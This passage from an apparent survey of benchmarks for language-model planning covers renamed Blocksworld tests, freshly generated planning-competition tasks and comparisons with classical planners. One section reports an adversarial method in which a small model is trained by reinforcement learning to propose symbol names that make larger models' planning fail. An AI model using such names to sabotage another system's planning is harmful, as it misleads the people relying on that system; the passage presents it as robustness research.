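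The successes are easier to interpret than the drop. o1-preview solved 224 problems written in strings that did not exist when it was trained, so it can't have memorized the plans. Earlier models had scored zero on such problems. o1-preview must have worked from the stated rules, or at least used them to recognize the problem. Renaming also led it to make new errors. In one run with a solved example in the prompt, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable Randomized problems impossible, a mistake it never made on ordinary Blocksworld.

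### More recent scores

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested five models on 100 Mystery problems, three times each. They also tested each model with a solver for answer set programming (ASP), a way of stating problems as logical rules. The model writes the rules, the solver searches for solutions that satisfy them, and the model reads the output and either accepts it or revises the rules.

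| Model | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3% | 13.7% |

DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five that isn't a reasoning model, still scores close to what GPT-4 scored with the translation key. The four reasoning models all beat o1-preview's 52.8% without help.

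The scores with the solver instead measure how well a model translates the problem into correct code. Once the rules are correct, the solver does the search, and renaming doesn't affect it, just as it doesn't affect Fast Downward. On Mystery Blocksworld, o4-mini did worse with the solver than alone, although its average across all the benchmarks in the study rose from 63.4% to 82.3%. The average of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose further, from 43.3% to 86.9%, and Ishay and Lee suggest that Flash may be relatively better at writing code and o4-mini at direct reasoning. Scores also depend heavily on how much help a model gets with the programming language. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98.3% with a short guide to ASP in its prompt but only 69% without one, which is worse than it did alone.

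Ishay and Lee didn't run the same models on ordinary Blocksworld, so their figures show how well the models do on Mystery problems but not how much renaming lowers their scores. The models also date from 2025. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% over four PlanBench sets, as reported in the previous section, and one of those sets was renamed Blocksworld. If the four sets counted equally, it must have scored at least 88% on each, so the Mystery set is approaching saturation too.

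### Renaming by degrees

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested renaming without changing the format. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open conventional model, the PDDL files of 40 Blocksworld instances and replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. The instances, rules and shortest plans stayed the same.

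| Share of names replaced | Valid plans, of 40 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 (67.5%) | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 (62.5%) | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 (47.5%) | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 (37.5%) | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 (40.0%) | 26–55% |

Qwen never refused to answer. Its additional failures were plans with malformed actions or with actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

The difference between the two ends is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real, but 40 instances are too few to interpret the changes between steps, including the slight rise at the end. The four-action version of Blocksworld has only nine names to replace, so "25%" means about two of them, and the result may depend on which two. The instances were small, with shortest plans of at most ten actions, and Qwen could write at most 2,048 tokens, a fraction of what reasoning models use. How reasoning models would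 respond to partial renaming remains open.

The study also shows, by accident, why the ordinary and renamed problems must be the same instances. In a separate test, Debnath and colleagues generated the ordinary and Mystery problems independently, and the same Qwen model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones. That result alone would suggest that renaming makes no difference, or even helps. A smaller Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 40% to zero on the same two sets.

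Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole 27.5-point drop to how easily the model can interpret the words. Their design rules out a change in the difficulty of the underlying problems, but not an effect of memory. The ordinary Blocksworld domain file is widely available online, and if a model has learned it, renaming makes the problems no longer match its training data.

### Three explanations for a drop

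A score may fall after renaming for at least three reasons.

- **Lost memory.** The model had learned problems, plans or a solution procedure in the usual vocabulary and can no longer find them.
- **Lost meaning.** Ordinary words carry useful information. Anyone who reads "pick up" expects to be holding something afterwards. With "attack" this help is gone, and the word may suggest something false.
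- **Extra work.** The model has to look up what each symbol does again and again, which takes more steps and leaves more room for slips.

Renaming can lower a model's score by making it harder to recall Blocksworld examples from training, and only this part of the drop is evidence of leakage in the usual sense. The new names can also make the planning itself harder. Even a person who had never heard of Blocksworld would probably plan faster and more accurately with "pick up" than with "attack".

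The best evidence on how losing meaningful names affects performance comes from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block problems under 20 different sets of names. QwQ solved 96% of the problems with the ordinary names and between 5% and 65% with the others.

| Names for pick-up, put-down, stack, unstack | Solved |
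|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (original Mystery names) | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

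QwQ scored 5% with gardening terms and 48% with a set of gloomy mystical verbs. If lost memory explained the drop from renaming, these scores should have been about the same, because all new names break the match with the training data. The words themselves must therefore be responsible for most of the difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that names lower scores most when they belong together and suggest a coherent alternative story, which the model then has trouble disregarding. The names "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down even mean nearly the opposite of what the actions do. Cooking terms don't fit the pattern well, because they also tell a coherent story, yet QwQ did about as well with them as with invented words.

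The researchers found further evidence for this by altering QwQ's internal activations where the renamed words occurred. In the early layers, even mixing in random noise improved accuracy, presumably because it weakened the misleading associations.

False associations can't fully explain the drop, though. The invented words "flixate" and "grample" have no misleading meanings, yet QwQ still solved only 29% of the problems with them, 67 points below its ordinary score. The remaining explanations are lost access to memorized material, the absence of helpful meaning and extra work, but how much each contributes is unknown.

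QwQ wrote about 3,600 tokens per ordinary problem and 16,000 per problem with the original Mystery names. Its internal representations of the renamed actions kept changing for roughly the first 7,000 tokens, until the one for "attack" resembled those for other names for picking up a block. Around then, QwQ typically moved from examining single actions to chaining them into plans. The experiment capped sequences at 24,576 tokens, and successful solutions often took 15,000 to 20,000, so QwQ may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens. o1-preview took twice as long on Mystery problems as on ordinary ones, so its apparent token cap may have had the same effect.

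### Names chosen to do damage

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names most likely to make a model's planning fail. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a larger model failed to plan with the names it proposed. They compared these names with random English words and with names the small model had produced before this training, when asked for deceptive ones.

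| Blocksworld, one attempt | Ordinary names | Random words | Deceptive names | Trained names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

The same version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.7% in Ishay and Lee's test on Mystery Blocksworld. The problems and prompts differed, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that Ishay and Lee used a well-known benchmark whose names have been public for years, whereas Obadinma and Zhu generated new names. A score on renamed Blocksworld is hard to interpret unless the names used are reported with it.

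R1 seems to have been able to fix many of its mistakes. When it could retry after a checking program reported its errors, for three rounds in total, it solved 80% of problems with random words, 96% with the deceptive names and 76% with the trained names. o4-mini gained less, rising from 44% to 52% with random words.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each renamed symbol from the rules. It mostly succeeded, even for sets of names it had failed to plan with. When they rewrote the tasks using R1's translations, R1 planned well again. They show this mainly for a simpler task, in which an agent has to reach an object on a grid. In Blocksworld, R1 had somewhat more trouble with the translation but still recovered most of the symbols.

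This improves on the translation key that GPT-4 received in 2024, because R1 translated first and planned afterwards. It shows that R1 could interpret the renamed rules when that was its only task, so its failures came from interpreting and planning at once. Obadinma and Zhu found no sign that very long inputs or odd-looking text were the main cause. But the translation can't show whether renaming hurts R1 by removing helpful word meanings or by blocking recall of what it has read, because translating restores both. When "attack" turns back into something like "pick up", the model regains the helpful word and everything it has read about picking up blocks.

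### Why a small drop proves little

Renaming doesn't change a problem's structure. There are still four actions, two that take one object and two that take two, and their preconditions are still related in the same way. A model that recognizes this pattern can translate the problem into Blocksworld, apply the two-stage rule and translate the plan back. Its score would hardly fall, even though it relied on a learned procedure throughout.

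QwQ's best score after renaming, 65%, came with random strings, which look like the hardest names. In its reasoning, QwQ identified the task as Blocksworld, matched each string to the usual action and finished in about 2,000 tokens. It never did this with the other names. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data. The structure was the same under all 20 sets of names, so the random strings themselves were probably the clue. Random strings have become a well-known way of disguising Blocksworld. A model may therefore have learned to expect Blocksworld when a planning problem is full of them, in which case the renaming method has itself introduced a new leak.

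A more thorough way to disguise Blocksworld is to change the story as well as the names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* rewrote it as a problem about graphs, and Gemini 3.0 Pro still did well.

### The dispute over the method

Researchers who use renaming reason that the rules in the prompt are complete and don't depend on names, so a system that plans from the rules should be as unaffected as Fast Downward. Valmeekam and colleagues regard the near-zero scores of conventional models as a sign that these models retrieve approximate answers instead of planning. Renaming also takes little work, because the same problems, checker and reference plans remain usable. The results may matter in practice whatever their cause. Obadinma and Zhu point out that real tasks don't always come with helpful names, and that an attacker could replace good names with bad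 ones.

The objection is that renaming changes a domain's words but not its structure, which a model may also have memorized. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of how language models can write planning models in languages such as PDDL, describes Mystery Blocksworld as a way to find out whether test domains have leaked into training data. It also reports the concern that models may memorize the structure of code, "rendering string obfuscation ineffective", and calls for benchmarks that change their domains regularly. The work it cites for this concern is about writing computer programs, not planning, so it supports the objection only by analogy. QwQ's response to random strings is more direct evidence.

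Both sides have a point, but about different uses of the test. Renaming is a good test of whether a model can plan when the words don't help. GPT-4 almost never could, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually can. As a test for leakage, renaming can both give false alarms and miss real cases. QwQ's scores vary by 43 points between sets of new names for reasons unrelated to leakage, and a model that recognizes the renamed problem as Blocksworld loses little even if it has memorized everything about Blocksworld.

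### Controls that would separate the explanations

The missing control is a new domain. Suppose researchers write a planning domain that no model can have seen, with sensible names and about the same difficulty as Blocksworld, and then rename both domains in the same way. In the new domain, renaming takes away helpful meaning and adds work, but there is no memory to lose. Let B and N be a model's scores on Blocksworld and the new domain with ordinary names, and B′ and N′ its scores after renaming. Then

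drop due to lost memory = (B − B′) − (N − N′).

If renaming lowers a model's score from 96% to 60% on Blocksworld and from 80% to 55% on the new domain, the drops are 36 and 25 points. Only the extra 11 points on Blocksworld would count as the effect of losing memorized material. If the two domains are equally hard, the 5-point advantage of B′ over N′ comes from familiarity that renaming didn't remove, such as a learned procedure. An ordinary renaming test misses this familiarity.

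In practice, matching the two domains is difficult. They should have similar numbers of names and similar plan lengths, and neither score should be close to 0% or 100%, where a given loss of ability changes the score less. Obadinma and Zhu's results come closest to such a comparison because they also include two grid tasks. Replacing names with random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 33 points in Blocksworld but only 10 and 3 points in the grid tasks, as one would expect if it had memorized more about Blocksworld. However, o4-mini's score fell by 48 points in Blocksworld and 36 and 6 points in the grid tasks, so the drop in one grid task was nearly as large. The grid tasks are also public and differ from Blocksworld in difficulty, so we can't tell from these results whether memorization explains the larger drops in Blocksworld.

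Different kinds of names within Blocksworld would help to divide up the rest of the drop:

| Names | Usual wording | Helpful meaning | Easy to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up, put-down | yes | yes | yes |
| lift, set-down | no | yes | yes |
| action-1, action-2 | no | no | yes |
| 16 random characters | no | no | no |
| release for pick-up, grasp for put-down | no | misleading | yes |

A drop from the first row to the second would suggest that the model depends on exact wording it has seen before. The change in score from synonyms to numbered labels would show how much meaningful names help, and the change from labels to random strings would show how much awkward symbols lower the score. All versions would need the same instances, the same prompt format and a generous token limit. Where a model's reasoning is readable, researchers should also check where the model identifies the task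 as Blocksworld, because the new names no longer disguise the task after that point.

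## Competition tasks generated afresh

Instead of renaming the terms in a benchmark, researchers can keep its vocabulary and replace its problems with new and much larger ones. Corrêa and colleagues did this for eight domains from the International Planning Competition, and the best language model in their study solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner. The competition comes from the planning field, where researchers had already grown tired of Blocksworld once.

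### How planning researchers moved on from Blocksworld

For many years, researchers expected a new planner to solve Sussman's anomaly, a Blocksworld problem from 1973 in which finishing either half of the goal first means undoing it later. Howe and Dahlman (2002) write in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* that researchers tired of the domain and called for others. Researchers held a workshop on benchmarks in 1990 and built simulated environments such as TileWorld and TruckWorld. By 1992, the planner UCPOP came with 117 problems in 21 domains.

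Slaney and Thiébaux (2001), in *Blocks World Revisited*, argued that researchers were blaming Blocksworld for the faults of careless experiments. They found that the best-known Blocksworld problems are atypical, because they need only short plans and their optimal plans are easy to find. Success on those problems therefore showed little about Blocksworld in general. To fix this, they wrote a generator that produces every arrangement of blocks with equal probability, and they supplied fast specialized algorithms to compare general planners against. PlanBench's 600 small problems also need only short plans, none longer than 16 steps.

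Most of the field looked for new domains instead. The International Planning Competition began in 1998 with five planners and seven domains, one of which no developer had seen beforehand. Drew McDermott, who organized it, also disguised some logistics problems with meaningless names, long before Mystery Blocksworld. The disguise could mislead only the people who developed the planners. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) treats the competition's results since then as a record of how the field's methods have changed.

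New domains alone did not make comparisons trustworthy. Howe and Dahlman tested eight common assumptions about such comparisons by running 13 versions of seven planners on well over a thousand problems. They asked developers which problems they had used while building their planners. Of the nine versions the researchers could check, eight did significantly better on those problems than on the rest. One planner solved 85% of its development problems and 26% of the others, excluding runs that timed out. Part of that gap may reflect developers' preference for problems their planners can nearly solve. But the gap also suggests that developers' choices can tailor a program to a benchmark, even without training data.

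The choice of domains also affected which planner ranked higher. Howe and Dahlman drew five domains at random, ranked the planners by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times. Only 27% of the pairs of planners kept the same order in all ten draws. With 30 domains per draw, the figure was 56%. Results also depended on the order in which a domain file listed its actions and preconditions, although this order does not affect which plans are valid. Three of the 13 planner versions solved some orderings but not others for about 40% of the problems.

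Howe and Dahlman recommended that researchers choose domains at random when they want to make general claims, include reordered copies of problems, and remove problems that have become easy. They wrote that many problems "no longer distinguish performance", which is what saturation now means for language models. Their own study counted a problem as solved whenever a planner reported success, but inspection showed that some of the plans did not work. Validators can fix this weakness.

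For the 2004 competition, the organizers concentrated on variety. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the seven domains in 1998 and three of the six in 2002 were variants of transportation. Earlier work by Hoffmann suggested that the leading planners owed much of their speed to such similarities. The organizers wanted domains that reflect real applications, differ in structure, use a language that most planners support, and are neither too easy nor too hard for planners of the time. They started from five applications, including airport ground traffic, oil pipelines and the restoration of power after a fault, but simplifying them removed much of the realism. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that they could just as well have invented some of the resulting domains from scratch.

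They also mention Movie, a domain from 1998 in which adding objects doesn't make a problem harder, because every instance has the same set of reachable states. Debnath and colleagues measured how well the number of objects predicts the length of the shortest plan in small problems. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.76 in Blocksworld and only 0.54 in Logistics. The number of objects is therefore a rough guide to a problem's difficulty and a poor basis for comparing difficulty across domains.

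### The domains of the 2023 competition

The organizers of the International Planning Competition keep the domains secret until the contest to prevent teams from tailoring their programs to them. In the 2023 Learning Track, teams submitted programs that learn from example tasks, and the organizers then ran these programs on domains the teams had not seen. The track had ten domains, each with 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard test tasks (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023, *IPC 2023*).

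Corrêa and colleagues chose eight of the ten domains and generated 45 new tasks in each, with the same distribution of sizes as the competition. For each domain, the table gives the range of sizes and, in the last column, a simplified version of the procedure that Seipp and Segovia-Aguas published for solving it.

| Domain | Task | Published procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange 5 to 477 blocks | take apart whatever is out of place, then build the goal towers |
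| Childsnack | make sandwiches for 4 to 284 children, some allergic to gluten, and serve them | make all the sandwiches, put them on one tray and go from table to table |
| Floortile | have robots paint 12 to 899 tiles in a pattern without crossing painted tiles | line the robots up at the top and paint each column downwards |
| Miconic | take 1 to 470 lift passengers to their floors | sweep up and then down, stopping wherever someone gets in or out |
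| Rovers | have 1 to 29 planetary rovers collect samples and images and transmit the data | give each job to a suitable rover, then send the data |
| Sokoban | push 1 to 78 boxes to their goal positions | none |
| Spanner | walk one way down a corridor, collect some of 1 to 474 single-use spanners and tighten nuts at the end | pick up enough spanners on the way |
| Transport | deliver packages with 3 to 49 vehicles | deliver one package at a time with a single vehicle |

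In every domain except Sokoban, these procedures solve every task, though often with longer plans than necessary. The organizers know of no such procedure for Sokoban. They made sure their Sokoban puzzles were solvable by first pushing the boxes around an open grid and then adding walls only where the agent had not been.

### 360 new tasks

The study first appeared in November 2025. Its revised version adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison. Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the task, along with two worked examples from other domains (Gripper and Logistics). It also received a short checklist, which included the requirement that every action be applicable where it occurs. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans.

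The language models were compared with three classical planners. LAMA is a common baseline in studies of language models. DecStar won the 2023 competition's track for fast planning, and Scorpion Maidu won its track for satisficing planning. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and Seipp helped build Scorpion Maidu, and Seipp co-organized the Learning Track, so they had little reason to favour the language models.

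| Solved, of 45 | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 19 | 21 | 35 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 33 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 5 | 10 | 26 | 25 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 27 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
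| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 16 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Total, of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 157 | 205 | 233 | 245 |

This ability is recent. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, compared with 205 for GPT-5. In September 2024, o1-preview solved 23.6% of Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro has now solved 76% of a set with up to 477 blocks. If the new tasks keep the competition's equal split between easy, medium and hard, 15 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks have at least 160 blocks, and Gemini must have solved at least four of them.

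GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, a 1,729-step solution to a Miconic task. Several other valid plans exceed 200 steps. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a whole 1,729-step plan right about 18% of the time. GPT-5 must therefore either be very accurate at such repetitive work or have corrected its mistakes before answering.

### Where the lead comes from

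Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 tasks, or 3.1 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the difference, so the totals alone don't show that either is better. The two differ much more within individual domains. Gemini solved 21 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and 15 more in Spanner, but 15 fewer in Rovers and 9 fewer in Miconic. Removing either Childsnack or Spanner alone would have put Scorpion Maidu first.

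A ranking based on eight domains is fragile, as Howe and Dahlman's experiment would predict. The two domains that Corrêa and colleagues left out, Ferry and Satellite, might well have changed it. LAMA scored 87.3 of a possible 90 points on Satellite in the 2023 competition, so a language model had almost no room to outscore it there. A user could also choose the most suitable planner for each domain. Picking the best of the three in every row of the table gives 253 solved tasks, eight more than Gemini.

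Spanner shows what kind of problem favours a language model. Many planners, including LAMA, estimate how far a state is from the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false. This often works well. In the study by Debnath and colleagues, one such estimate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the length of the shortest plan in Blocksworld and 0.98 in Logistics. But the assumption removes all the difficulty of Spanner, where each spanner breaks after one use and the corridor is one-way, so a spanner left behind can't be collected later. If spanners never broke, one could tighten every nut, so the estimate doesn't improve when the planner collects a second.

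LAMA solved exactly a third of the Spanner tasks, and its longest plan there had 21 steps. The largest easy tasks in the competition need about that many, so LAMA probably solved only the easy third. The solution is obvious to someone who reads the rules, because they only need to collect one spanner for each nut. Adding more nuts makes the plan longer but no harder to think of. GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 tasks.

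Rovers also has a published procedure, but following it requires keeping track of much more. A model has to find a rover with the right equipment and a route that rover can use, calibrate its camera, take the picture from a suitable place and then drive somewhere within sight of the lander. The hard tasks have up to 200 objectives and 200 locations. The planners solved 28 to 34 of the 45 tasks, and the best language model solved 16. It's not clear from the scores how many failures came from choosing badly and how many from losing track.

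### Renamed tasks and recognized domains

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with random strings in place of the names of actions, predicates and objects. The number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1, which had solved 20 tasks with the ordinary names, solved none.

The researchers could read Gemini's reasoning, and it shows that the model sometimes recognized a renamed domain, as QwQ had recognized Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random strings, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The next table groups the domains this way and gives the number of tasks solved with ordinary names, then with random strings.

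| Domain | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19 → 3 | 21 → 12 | 28 → 25 | 35 → 39 | 34 → 31 |
| Floortile | 5 → 0 | 10 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 26 → 13 | 25 → 18 |
| Sokoban | 10 → 0 | 15 → 7 | 11 → 6 | 14 → 11 | 15 → 14 |
| Transport | 16 → 9 | 27 → 21 | 20 → 23 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 34 |
| **Recognized by Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 50 → 12 | 73 → 43 | 63 → 56 | 105 → 91 | 104 → 97 |
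| Childsnack | 33 → 28 | 38 → 33 | 41 → 29 | 41 → 31 | 44 → 40 |
| Miconic | 27 → 14 | 35 → 28 | 20 → 10 | 31 → 23 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers | 9 → 5 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 6 | 11 → 13 | 16 → 15 |
| Spanner | 38 → 34 | 45 → 38 | 31 → 41 | 45 → 45 | 45 → 44 |
| **Not recognized** | 107 → 81 | 132 → 109 | 98 → 86 | 128 → 112 | 141 → 134 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group, or 7% of its successes in the recognized domains and 5% in the others. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling known domains can't fully explain its ability, since it kept nearly all its successes in domains it never identified. The 134 tasks it solved in those domains are good evidence for this conclusion.

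The equal losses in Blocksworld and Childsnack are weaker evidence that recognition made no difference. A model that recognized Blocksworld could fall back on its knowledge of the domain, which should make its loss smaller there than in Childsnack. But a model that knows a domain well under its usual names also loses more from renaming, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

The other models' results make this plausible. GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the four domains that Gemini recognized and 17% in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%, respectively. Nobody knows whether these two models recognized any of the domains. If they mostly did not, their losses suggest how much Gemini 3.1 Pro might have lost if it had not recognized the domains. Another possible reason for the pattern is that Floortile and Sokoban take place on grids, and rebuilding a grid from hundreds of pairs of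 random strings is hard even for a model that has never heard of either domain.

Chance also makes the comparison less certain. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, Gemini 3 Pro four more Blocksworld tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten more Spanner tasks. Random strings don't make a problem easier. Some of these gains may come from models reasoning longer when the names are unfamiliar, but some are probably luck, because each model had only one attempt per task.

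If one task in ten changes between solved and unsolved by chance alone, the net change in a group of 180 tasks has a standard deviation of √18, or about 4 tasks. The difference between the net changes of two such groups has a standard deviation of about 6. If each group lost seven tasks, recognition could then still account for as many as a dozen solved tasks, or it would be possible that it had no effect.

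A model may have seen a domain before even if its reasoning never names it. For example, it might apply a familiar routine for serving sandwiches without writing "Childsnack". Childsnack and Spanner, which account for 84 of the 134 successes, also have the simplest procedures of the eight domains, and a capable model could work them out from the action definitions alone. That would be real reasoning about an unfamiliar domain, but it would involve hardly any search.

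### What new instances leave open

Newly generated tasks rule out the narrowest kinds of leakage. The training data could not have included a particular 477-block problem or its solution, and a near-duplicate of a problem that size is very unlikely. The domains, however, are all public. Blocksworld and Miconic were in the competition by 2000 and Rovers by 2002. The organizers of the 2023 track put all their tasks and code online, along with slides that give a procedure for every domain except Sokoban. A model trained on those slides would already have learned how to solve seven of the eight domains. The prompt in the main experiment also names the domain.

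Classical planners have a similar advantage because their developers have worked with the older domains for two decades. Howe and Dahlman found that planners do best on the problems their developers used. All three planners solved every Miconic task, though it is unknown how much tuning contributed.

Only new domains would remove both advantages. The competition supplies some at each edition, and ICAPS, the conference that hosts it, lists providing new problems for future research as one of the competition's goals in *International Planning Competitions 2023* (2023). The numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition (2026), which add quantities such as fuel to the usual true-or-false facts, accepted new domains until March 2026. A domain published after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. That protection lasts only until the next generation of models, so researchers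 would have to run their tests soon after each contest.

The number of tasks per domain is small too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34 successes out of 45 in Blocksworld give a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 86%, and its lead of five tasks over Scorpion Maidu is only about 1.2 standard errors. The difference in Childsnack, 44 against 23, is far larger than chance would explain. More tasks would be easy to generate, but each one requires a long run of a large model.

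The planners and language models also had very different computing resources. Each planner ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and usually needed only seconds for the tasks it solved. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tried to make conditions more even by giving planners and a language model the same 180 seconds for each of 102 competition Blocksworld problems. Equal time still does not mean equal computation, because a GPU cluster does far more computation per second than one core.

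A larger budget may not have helped the planners much. Howe and Dahlman found that raising the time limit from 15 to 30 minutes made no significant difference for the planners of their day, which tended either to succeed quickly or not at all. More memory might help more, since planners that store every state they visit can run out of memory before they run out of time. The language models also had limits. With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens, so the cap may have caused some of its failures.

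Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, regardless of its length. They acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

### Is the question settling?

In 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group developed PlanBench, wrote in Communications of the ACM that nothing in how language models are trained or used suggests they can do "any type of principled reasoning". Corrêa and colleagues cite that article among the work their results overturn. They write that the question "can LLMs plan?" is becoming settled and researchers should now ask what to build with models that can plan.

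Seven of the eight domains have a short procedure that solves any task without search, and the reasoning traces show Gemini using the familiar two-stage rule in Blocksworld. So even if all 245 plans are valid, a high score in these seven domains, as in Blocksworld alone, doesn't show that a model can choose between alternatives when no procedure is available. Only Sokoban requires this, and the best language models solved just a third of its tasks.

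This is the strongest reply, but the Sokoban results support it less well than they first appear to. The planners, which are built for search, solved only 17 to 22 of the same 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. The seven-task gap between Gemini and the best planner is about 1.5 standard errors. The puzzles are also very large, with up to 78 boxes, so most of the failures probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the weaknesses of any particular solver. In September 2024, o1-preview by itself solved just 12.7% of a set of Sokoban puzzles.

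Anyone who raises the objection also has to explain where the procedures come from. If Gemini worked out from random strings that it should collect one spanner per nut before reaching the gate, it anticipated a dead end that LAMA's estimate doesn't detect, which most people would call planning. But it may instead have recalled the trick from the organizers' slides. The study can't show which happened, and this part of the question seems the furthest from settled.

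A different reply is that planning may not be a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models questions about separate parts of planning and fitted item response models with one to four underlying abilities. The version with two abilities explained the answers best. One ability covers local matters, such as whether an action is allowed and what state it leads to. The other covers what can be reached from a state and which facts every plan must bring about on the way to the goal.

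In the best-fitting version, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two terms, one for each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second answers correctly 27% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely improved the second. If this held for frontier models, rising scores in domains with easy procedures could hide a lasting weakness in the second ability.

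However, the largest models in that study have 27 billion parameters, and the results of Corrêa and colleagues don't fit the pattern well. In Spanner and Floortile, a solver that can't tell what will still be reachable later can fail by walking past a spanner it needs or trapping a robot behind painted tiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all three planners in both domains. It may have followed a learned procedure, but if so, the weakness that Huang and colleagues describe matters only in domains for which a model has no procedure.

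### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have rerun the 360 tasks with newer models. Results from other tests suggest uneven progress. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets and over 90% in the fourth when it worked within a system that wrote PDDL and called a planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, even though Gemini 3 Flash reached 97% on the same sets without such a system.

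Much of the recent work is about what to build. Seipp argued in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that language models don't need to plan because they can write planners, and that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, see the whole field moving toward having language models write planners, because a generated planner can run many times without calling the language model again.

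In *LeanPlan* (2026), a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a heuristic for each domain, a function that estimates the remaining cost from a given state. It also wrote a machine-checked proof that the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that a standard search using the heuristic will find an optimal plan. The system solved 281 of 900 test tasks from all ten domains of the 2023 Learning Track, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221.

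The system also solved 67 of 270 tasks from three domains that were unpublished before the experiments, compared with 51 for Scorpion. Its advantage was 31% on these domains and 27% on the public ones, so it did not depend on having seen the domain in training. The 360 tasks lack this control, although it tests how well a model writes guidance for a search program. Researchers could also use the three domains to test how well a model plans by itself, by giving it the tasks directly and asking for any valid plan.

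## Very large Blocksworld problems with known shortest plans

Coverage ignores wasted steps. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) reports that o1-preview's Blocksworld plans often reached the goal but contained unnecessary actions. A score that compares a plan's length with the shortest possible length would capture this, but the planners that could find the shortest length fail on large problems.

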